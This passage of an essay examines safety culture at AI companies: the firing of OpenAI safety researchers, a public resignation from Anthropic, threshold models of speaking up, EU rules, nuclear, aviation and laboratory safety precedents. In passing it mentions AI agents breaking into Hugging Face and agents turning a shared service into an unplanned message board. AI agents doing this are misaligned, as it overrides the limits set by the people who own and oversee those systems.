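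The three researchers were fired after an argument about models' written reasoning, which gives people some idea of how a model arrives at its answers. They feared that new designs would hide more of it. On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that revealed less of this reasoning, and OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

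OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The leaders added that they generally keep personnel matters private. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

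The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets first.

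Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

An outsider can't settle this without seeing what the investigators found. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, including safety researchers. But colleagues will draw their own conclusions about why the three lost their jobs, and Korbak says some have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but staff could have this fear whatever OpenAI's actual reasons were, as long as they can't tell what the three did wrong.

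Some staff also remember earlier cases. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two other researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

In an open letter, the three researchers said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls the quality of those rules an important early test. A written rule could reduce fear if it specified which messaging app to use, what to delete from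 a document and who can approve a conversation, because researchers wouldn't have to work out the limits from what their colleagues seem to get away with.

SB 53 may not protect an employee who reports concerns to a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. The act covers complaints to managers and to government, but it doesn't list these evaluators among the people to whom an employee can safely report.

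### Granovetter's hundred people

Whether a person speaks often depends on how many others already have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled the consequences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will.

If the people in a crowd of 100 have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them will eventually riot. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on through the crowd. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop after the first person, because nobody would be willing to be second.

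Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or less. Once *r* people have acted, *F*(*r*) people are willing to act, and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the original crowd, *F*(*r*) is always one more than *r* until everyone has joined. After the change, *F*(1) = 1, so the process stops at one person.

The same crowd can represent 100 researchers worried about a release. If the researcher with threshold 0 resigns, the outcome depends on whether she says why.

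| Situation | Researchers who speak publicly |
|---|---|
| Thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| The person with threshold 0 leaves quietly | 0 |
| The person with threshold 0 leaves and says why | 100, including her |

Real thresholds aren't so evenly spaced, but a small change in them can still change the outcome abruptly. In another of Granovetter's examples, thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About 4 people in 100 end up acting if the standard deviation is 12, and nearly everyone does if it is 13. An observer who saw only the results would think the two groups had completely different opinions.

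The model explains events better than it predicts them, because nobody can see a threshold and an observer can always invent a set of thresholds that fits what happened. Some colleagues also have more influence than others. Granovetter allowed for this by letting a friend's action count for more than a stranger's, and in a laboratory a famous scientist's action might count for even more.

### The letter for Sam Altman's return

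OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday morning, around 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By that evening, more than 700 had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal.

OpenAI employees had several reasons for signing the letter that demanded Altman's return, according to later press reports. Many were loyal to him or to one another, and the board had barely explained its decision to fire him. Employees were also expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. Some felt pressure from colleagues. Business Insider reported that long-serving employees phoned others late on Sunday night and urged them to sign.

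The threshold model fits how quickly people signed. Someone who would never have been among the first ten to sign could safely be the 600th, and by then refusing was more conspicuous than signing. But if nearly everyone wanted Altman back, or wanted the share sale to go ahead, they would have signed without any encouragement. A secret ballot would have helped distinguish the two explanations. If 95% signed the letter but only 70% voted for Altman in private, peer pressure would probably explain the difference.

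Transformer identified four employees who apparently didn't sign: Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike, although Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by the following May, including Aschenbrenner, whom the company dismissed. Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to share information confidentially with the investigators who later reviewed Altman's dismissal. Raising doubts about him in private was apparently much harder than supporting him in public.

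### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Social influence worked in the opposite direction in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

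One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and that this was good. Within days, colleagues were saying similar things under their own names. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote that concern among employees increased with seniority. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements.

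More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow AI development, so Coxon wasn't really the person with threshold 0. Wang, who signed it, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the companies' staff. But the letter asked for a policy, which is easier than saying publicly how frightened you are, as people did in September.

People in the group chats already knew what their colleagues thought, so pluralistic ignorance explains less of their silence than one might expect. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said they had been afraid of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, in a post that Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* published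 in Croatian. His colleagues may have needed to see how the outside world would react to somebody who stated that fear plainly.

Leaving also cost Coxon money, which made him easier to believe. He resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Some AI enthusiasts saw his exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favor the biggest companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. People in that community did help spread his message quickly.

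Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead to corner-cutting. A reporting channel would have been little use to him because he objected to the company's strategy, which no rule prohibited.

Seven months earlier, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had also resigned with a public letter. He warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that other researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time. Sharma was more senior than Coxon, but no comparable wave of public statements followed his resignation.

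His letter was vaguer than Coxon's, and no AI agents had yet broken into Hugging Face. The difference in how others responded may have had little to do with either man. In Granovetter's model, the same act can lead everyone to follow or no one, depending on whether someone in the group is ready to go second.

### Staying or leaving

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most respected scientists, asked others to do the same. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety efforts inside the companies weren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race.

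Bengio's best evidence is his own experience. For years he played down warnings about AI because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, and says he believed what he needed to believe to carry on. If it happened to him at a university, it could certainly happen to someone whose salary and shares depend on the next model. He repeated his appeal in an interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, after Anthropic's stock market listing had made many of its employees rich.

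He also has an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers. He concedes that there are good reasons to stay, especially because insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

Many who stay think someone less careful would take their place. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that safety researchers he knows feel trapped between letting that happen and taking part in something enormously harmful. This argument for staying is stronger for some jobs than others. If a tester who insists on rereading the logs leaves, her replacement may not bother. But an engineer who makes models more capable can't say his caution improves the product unless he slows something down.

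Others want to use the threat of leaving. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff soon after Coxon resigned. She encouraged people who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure from staff and outsiders has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He thinks this is partly because companies fear that employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. An employee can repeat a threat to leave but can carry it out only once, which is a reason to stay as long as the threat remains believable.

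Hirschman saw how a threat to resign can stop being believable. A customer who switches toothpaste brands no longer has to care about the old one, but an AI researcher who resigns still lives in a world with her former employer's models. The more dangerous they become, the more she may feel that she has to stay. Hirschman noticed this reasoning among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government.

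Colleagues sometimes gave such doubters a recognized role, which made them easier to ignore. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly greeted his aide Bill Moyers at one meeting with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." A safety researcher can similarly become the person who always objects. Colleagues may listen politely, feel they have heard both sides, and go ahead with the launch.

A researcher may also stay silent because colleagues would stop listening if she objected to everything. Saving her objections for something important is sensible, but each launch may look slightly too minor to fight over. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on doing their own work as safely as possible.

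People who leave can say more, and others may find them more credible. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence, resigned in 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish and that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype.

Bengio's call could also make the companies less careful. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety researchers, which fits the pattern Hirschman described among parents, in which the people who care most leave first. If the most worried researchers leave quietly, those who remain hear fewer objections, and there may be nobody left willing to speak first. Resigning publicly avoids some of that loss, but each public resignation is less newsworthy than the last. David Robinson's essay about leaving OpenAI appeared only weeks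 after Coxon's post.

Benton found a compromise by leaving Anthropic for METR. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to its own employees', though not to the designs of its models. An evaluator in that position can see much of what happens inside the company without depending on it for promotion. But there are few such jobs, so most worried researchers will have to choose between staying and losing sight of the work.

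Researchers who stay can at least make it harder to fool themselves. A researcher could write a list now of what would make her resign, and give it to a friend who doesn't work in AI. If two years later the company has done three of those things and she is still explaining why it isn't the right time to leave, her friend can show her the list.

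## Rules that try to prescribe a safety culture

A worried researcher's decision to speak up, leave or keep quiet depends partly on how her colleagues usually react to bad news. Their reaction is part of the company's safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how it handles danger when no rule settles the matter. European regulators have tried to prescribe such a culture, even though nobody can order people to welcome an objection. They borrowed from industries that have worked on the problem since the 1980s.

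### Europe's "healthy risk culture"

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise, under Measure 8.3, to "promote a healthy risk culture". According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must also take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible for a model's risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure gives seven examples of a healthy culture, joined by "and/or", so a company could presumably comply without all seven.

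| Example in the Code | What an inspector could check | How a company could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff | Whether executives have ever delayed something they wanted on safety grounds | An annual email from the chief executive |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Who objected at meetings, and whether any decision changed | Minutes recording that the panel "discussed concerns" |
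| Risk assessors have suitable incentives and enough independence | Who sets their pay, and how people who delayed a release fared afterwards | A separate reporting line, while product managers still control the computing budget |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns | The questions, the response rate and each team's results | A single average for the whole company |
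| Staff use the reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | A random sample of reports, followed to their outcomes | Many trivial reports, quickly closed |
| The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year | Whether randomly chosen employees know whom to contact | A box to tick during annual training |
| Nobody retaliates against people who inform the authorities | Evaluations, transfers and departures after a report | A ban on retaliation that nobody monitors |

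An annual reminder is the easiest of these to verify and probably matters least. An inspector could learn much more from surveys, but the result depends on whose answers the company reports. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, of whom 40 test models for dangerous abilities. If 96% of the other staff feel comfortable raising concerns but only half of the testers do, the figure for the whole company is still 95.4%. The inspector needs the testers' results separately, but when results are reported for such a small team, some members may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

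The example about retaliation is broader than many company policies because it covers indirect harm such as bad evaluations and a hostile work environment. But it concerns people who take information to the authorities, so it does little to protect someone who only annoys her manager in a meeting. The independent experts who led the drafting for the European Commission thought existing legal protections for whistleblowers were too limited. They recommended that the EU's AI Office, which oversees the Code, open its own channel for anonymous reports.

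Measure 8.2 may do more for safety culture than the neighboring rule that mentions culture. It requires a company's management to check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when managers kept turning down its requests for chips, although the company would still have decided how much computing power was "appropriate".

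Signatories also have to keep track of their key decisions about risk and be ready to show the AI Office how they followed the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the start date for enforcing the underlying law. Its examples of enforcement are requests for information, access to models and recalls. They don't include interviews with staff, although an inspector would probably learn more about culture from a few interviews than from many documents.

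Banks have faced similar expectations for longer. In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, proposed guidance on how supervisors should assess a bank's risk culture. It covered the tone set by leaders, openness to challenge, and incentives, which the EU Code also covers. Supervisors have found this hard to put into practice. Starling Insights, a commercial publisher, reports that many supervisors thought the focus on leaders' tone was necessary but had achieved little, and that some had trouble using pay to change a culture.

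An inspector who checked only for the right procedures might have been satisfied with Silicon Valley Bank's records. Kroll and colleagues recount that its risk department ran a stress test, which showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The department then changed core assumptions in its model, and the bank carried on as before. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

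### Scores for twelve frameworks

A company can easily add a passage on culture to its safety framework. METR (2025) has even published an outline, based on the EU Code, that includes "Promotion of a healthy risk culture" as item 6.3. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

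Three of the criteria concern culture. They cover whether the framework expresses a strong commitment from leadership, whether it includes practices such as training and drills, and whether it protects people who speak up. Together, the three make up only 2.5% of the overall score.

| Company | Leaders' tone | Training, drills and similar practices | Speaking up | Culture overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
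| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

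NVIDIA scored 75% for describing regular safety drills and interviews that ask engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic scored 50% on the same criterion, mainly for mandatory information security training. G42, an Emirati company, scored well on speaking up, though SaferAI had helped write its framework.

The raters warn that they scored documents and that a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI came second on culture. It earned half marks for practices, partly for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI, and 75% on speaking up for promising to protect whistleblowers. But it refused anonymous reports and let management decide whether to investigate. It also released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework had promised. OpenAI got only 25% on speaking up because its framework didn't rule out retaliation, although a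 separate policy did.

These scores are therefore poor evidence about which company has the better culture. Some are also out of date, because Anthropic has rewritten its policy since the raters assessed it.

### Aircraft carriers

Much of the thinking behind these rules goes back to Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and their colleagues at Berkeley. In the 1980s they studied organizations that did very dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organizations.

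A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded deck with a mostly very young crew whose members change constantly. The researchers found that rank mattered a great deal in routine work, but when things got busy, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Several people watched each landing, and even a junior sailor could stop one. Crews trained constantly and talked through small mistakes before those mistakes could combine into a large one.

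The psychologist Karl Weick, who worked with Roberts, thought such crews stayed safe by continually looking for signs that something was wrong. He and his coauthors often told of a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Planes already in the air had to land elsewhere until someone found the tool. The next day the seaman was commended at a ceremony on deck.

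The ceremony was a highly effective social incentive because everyone on board saw what happened to a man who admitted an expensive mistake. But it would have meant little if the officers had first argued about whether a lost tool was worth the trouble. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that permission to raise concerns isn't enough unless the organization has agreed in advance to treat them as decisive.

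One example from the technology industry is the "error budget", which Google's reliability engineers helped popularize. A team that promises to keep a service running 99.9% of the time is allowed about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once it has used those minutes, it delays new features. Executives can usually overrule this, but the process is deliberately awkward and requires a written account of what went wrong. The error budget works partly because downtime quickly costs the company money, which isn't true of most catastrophic risks from AI.

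The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records and had no matching group with bad ones, so they couldn't show which habits accounted for those records. Aircraft carriers also repeat nearly the same operations thousands of times, whereas an AI company may change its models before its staff have learned how the old ones tend to fail.

### Power plants and cockpits

The phrase "safety culture" entered professional use through the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 the agency defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues the "attention warranted by their significance". The anthropologist Constance Perin pointed out that the hard part is deciding how significant an issue is in a particular case. In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a policy statement listing nine traits of a good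 safety culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns. The statement sets expectations but isn't a binding regulation.

American plants have a stronger mechanism than the list. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and rate each one. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how the institute's head showed the ratings, with names attached, to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive with a poor rating had to face his peers, who had good reason to care about his plant because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all of theirs.

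Aviation made it safer for individuals to admit their mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Some weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. The regulator will generally not penalize a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes even if they don't trust their employers.

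*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 AI experts about 27 safety measures. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information ranked highest, with 70% to 91% of the experts agreeing that they would work, depending on the type of risk. This is opinion, though, and even in aviation nobody can say how many crashes incident reports have prevented, because planes, training and air traffic control improved at the same time.

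The EU Code adopts part of the aviation approach by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing by the company. But the company files the report, so this doesn't protect the engineer who made the mistake. An AI version of the aviation system would let engineers report their mistakes to a neutral body that removed their names and, ideally, their employers' names.

### What surveys can predict

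Researchers usually measure culture through "safety climate", which is what workers say in surveys about how seriously their workplace takes safety. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Michael Christian and colleagues combined many earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's shared climate and its accidents and injuries. For individual workers' perceptions, the correlation was only −0.14. Squaring these correlations shows that climate is associated with about 15% of the variation in accidents for groups and 2% for individuals.

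The figure for groups is respectable, but it partly reflects the effect of injuries on safety climate. A year later, Jeremy Beus and colleagues reported in another meta-analysis that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than climate predicted injuries. Someone who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will naturally give the company a lower score. Workers' belief that management was committed to safety was the part of climate that predicted injuries most reliably. This supports the EU Code's emphasis on leadership, provided workers believe their leaders.

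These studies mostly count falls, cuts and similar injuries, which are common enough to analyze but may have little to do with disasters. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery had been falling before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel concluded that the company had mistaken fewer personal injuries for good control of its dangerous processes. Similarly, an AI company's staff could reliably lock their laptops and report suspicious emails while their tests missed a dangerous ability in a model.

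### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio noticed that a metal tube in the reactor's lid had shifted. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a cavity about the size of a football through more than six inches of the lid's steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water, and the lining was not designed to do that.

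There had been signs for years. Rust-colored deposits had built up on the lid, and staff had cleaned off only some of them. Workers had gone from changing the filters in the plant's radiation monitors about once a month to changing them every other day because they clogged so quickly. Staff dealt with each problem competently but didn't find out where the rust was coming from. The operator, FirstEnergy, later concluded that its managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required.

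Davis-Besse is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate culture. Thirteen years earlier, the NRC had declared that managers at every plant had a duty to foster a safety culture. It had inspectors permanently on site, but it asked fewer questions because it regarded the plant as a good performer.

In 2001, after other plants had found cracked tubes, the NRC asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant, but they compromised on a mid-February shutdown. The agency's inspector general found that a wish to spare the company the cost of an earlier shutdown had strongly influenced that decision.

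The workers made the discovery because they were at the lid looking for cracks, as the NRC had told operators to do. The NRC could make that specific technical demand without assessing the plant's attitudes. Culture still mattered, since people with a more questioning attitude would have traced the rust much earlier. But an inspector at an AI company might do better to ask why staff keep restarting a monitoring tool than to ask how they feel about safety.

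The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed until 2004 and required the company to fix problems in its management as well as its reactor. The industry's institute published its principles for a strong safety culture that same year. The near miss thus strengthened the push for rules about culture, even though the earlier expectations had not prevented it.

### Can culture control a complex system?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would produce disasters however good the people running them were. These were systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. An organization running such a system needs workers who can improvise when parts interact unexpectedly and strict central control when failures spread quickly, and Perrow doubted that it could have both.

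The carriers seem to be a counterexample, since their crews switched between the two as needed. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the disagreement by studying the American nuclear arsenal, which had seemed very reliable because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched the archives and found a long series of near misses.

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters into the air. An officer stopped the planes on the runway.

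The alarm network was meant to make the bases safer, but it nearly caused the accident. Sagan also thought intense loyalty, which the Berkeley group counted as a strength, led units to hide their mistakes. Defenders of high-reliability theory can answer that somebody did stop the planes, and that no near miss became a nuclear accident. La Porte also objected that his group had described how a few organizations managed unusually well and had never promised that others could copy them. The historical record doesn't settle the question, because a long run without disaster could reflect either skill or luck.

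AI agents fit Perrow's description fairly well. Agents at OpenAI turned a shared software service into an unplanned message board, and agents can take many steps before a person reads the first alert. If Perrow was right, a company should spend less effort on attitudes and more on limiting how far a failure can spread, for instance by separating systems that don't need to be connected.

### Who has to have the culture?

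The sociologist Susan Silbey makes a different objection, that talk of culture can hide who has power. In *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey 2009), she argues that people often reduce safety culture to the attitudes of individual workers, usually those with the least authority. She counted more than 2,250 articles that mentioned the phrase between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the previous decade. She links its spread to the weakening of regulation, lawsuits and trade unions, which had forced companies to bear the cost of accidents, though she doesn't claim that one caused the other.

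After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in safety culture between countries, which drew attention away from the company. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident. Government inspectors had found that plant in good order before the accident, but afterward they cited hundreds of longstanding violations.

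Silbey also criticizes the inquiry into a 1988 London train crash that killed 35 people, because its proposals for improving safety culture covered workers' recruitment, training and overtime but barely addressed how managers ran the railway. This example is weaker, since only managers can end excessive overtime. Davis-Besse supports her better, because the individuals charged were an engineer, an engineering manager and a contractor, although FirstEnergy itself paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the regulator.

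Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) share part of her concern. They argue that researchers who study only the safety-related part of a culture may lose the rigor that makes the concept of culture useful. A survey about reporting channels, for example, won't explain why everyone at a company admires the person who ships fastest.

The EU Code partly avoids Silbey's complaint, since it starts with leaders and mentions incentives and independence. But an employer could meet several of its examples by having only junior staff take the training, fill in the survey and learn whom to call. Silbey favors competing centers of power inside an organization. At an AI company, that might mean a safety team whose budget the product side can't cut.

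### Building a culture anyway

Kroll and colleagues borrow Silbey's observation that engineers often treat culture like an operating system they can install. A company may hear that dissent prevents disasters and appoint an official critic. Experiments have found that devil's advocates have little effect when the rest of the group knows that their objections are only part of the procedure. A critic also needs information, protection and some influence over the decision, or the company will only appear to scrutinize its plans.

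They still recommend that companies adopt many of the practices of high-reliability organizations. But they think companies will neglect these practices wherever the market rewards speed, unless regulators or others penalize companies for ignoring known hazards.

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, argues in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that most safety measures turn into box-ticking if the people applying them don't care about safety, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. People who do care can make good use of audits and standards. Cultures are hard to change once formed, which is a reason to start building a safety culture while the industry is young.

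He acknowledges several obstacles. Researchers disagree about the main dangers. A pilot who ignores a warning may die in the crash, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would probably fall on strangers, perhaps years later. The field took its habits from universities, where few people think about the risks of their own work, and from startups that admire speed. Companies also seldom hire people for caring about safety culture.

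Manheim's proposal depends heavily on leaders who already want safety, and those leaders need it least. For the others, he sees some use in audits, because a poor result lets everybody know that a company is careless. The nuclear executives experienced something similar in their private meetings. This kind of exposure could work among AI companies if their leaders believed that a disaster at one laboratory would bring restrictions on them all.

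He also worries that AI companies lack routines. Pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators until the response is automatic, but nobody knows exactly what an AI disaster would look like. A company could still rehearse how its staff respond to a warning. On the day before a launch, a junior tester could report a serious finding that only she and two directors knew to be staged. The directors would see how long the report took to reach someone who could stop the launch, and whether anyone pressured her to withdraw it. Staff might start to suspect that every alarm was a drill, so the company would have to remind them to treat each one as real until somebody proved otherwise.

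## Inspectors and safety officers inside research laboratories

A staged warning tests a company for a day, and for the rest of the year the company depends on safety officers and inspectors to notice when people ignore the rules. These officers work alongside the people they check and often rank below them. The closest evidence on how officers handle this position comes from university laboratories, where ambitious scientists also do dangerous work that outsiders struggle to understand.

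### Three thousand violations at Eastern University

In 1999 inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent five days at a research university with more than 500 laboratories and recorded over 3,000 violations. Huising and Silbey (2011) describe the inspection in *Governing the gap*, using the pseudonym Eastern for the university. Nearly all the violations were minor, and Eastern had no toxic spill on record. The EPA's main complaint was that it couldn't work out who was responsible for what. One laboratory was a model of good practice, while another had no accidents but couldn't show what it did to prevent them.

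Eastern settled the matter by promising to build a management system of training courses, checklists, inspections and records that would let it monitor itself. Scientists became formally responsible for safety in the laboratories they ran. Departments also hired safety coordinators, who had worked in laboratories but lacked advanced training in hazards such as radiation. From 2001 to 2007, a team of ethnographers sat in on the planning meetings, worked in the laboratories and interviewed the people involved.

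### Why professors could ignore the rules

*Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) describes a committee that spent years deciding what should happen to a scientist who broke the rules. One member, half joking, laid out the path of a complaint. A laboratory's safety representative asks the offender to stop. If that fails, she goes to the professor in charge, who says, "Don't bother me." She then turns to the department's coordinator, who tries the professor and gets the same answer, as does the head of department. The head can turn to the department's safety committee, which is "all powerful" but made up of professors who don't want to be bothered either.

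The university could in theory close a laboratory or dismiss a scientist, but the head of radiation protection remembered only three cases being escalated that far in more than 25 years. Laboratory staff also wanted to keep minor incidents off the record. One committee member pointed out that five people could then each warn the same offender without knowing about the other warnings.

The committee had some good reasons for leniency. Nobody wanted to police untidy students, and professors couldn't fix everything themselves. To get a broken fume hood repaired, they had to wait for the university's facilities office, which was notoriously slow and brushed them off too.

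Most of the daily safety work went to people with less power. A student, postdoc or technician inspected each laboratory every week, and some departments left the formal inspections entirely to nonacademic staff. The university's lawyer told the committee, "There can be a difference between who actually does everything and who is responsible." This may be sound law, but it means a student has to correct the professor who will write her job references. A junior engineer at an AI company could be in the same position if a famous research leader signed for the safety of a training run and left the checks to her.

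*Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) recounts the death of Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In December 2008 she spilled a chemical that burns on contact with air. Her sweater caught fire, and she died 18 days later. Two months before the accident, inspectors had told Patrick Harran, the professor in charge, that people in his laboratory weren't wearing lab coats. Nobody fixed the problem, and the inspectors didn't follow up. Prosecutors charged Harran, then agreed in 2014 to suspend the case in return for community service and a $10,000 payment. The next year the American Association for the Advancement of Science dropped his nomination for a fellowship after Sangji's family objected.

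Basbug and colleagues also analyzed 5,057 violations in 236 laboratories at one university between 2006 and 2010. The overall average was 6.6 violations a year. After adjusting for laboratory size, department and number of publications, laboratories under tenured professors had about three more violations a year than those under untenured ones. This difference disappeared when the analysis also adjusted for research funding. Doubling a laboratory's funding was associated with roughly half a violation more a year.

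Money therefore seems to have mattered more than rank, although the effect was small and richer laboratories may simply do more hazardous experiments. Inspectors may also have been lenient with powerful professors, in which case the true difference would be larger.

### What can go down the drain?

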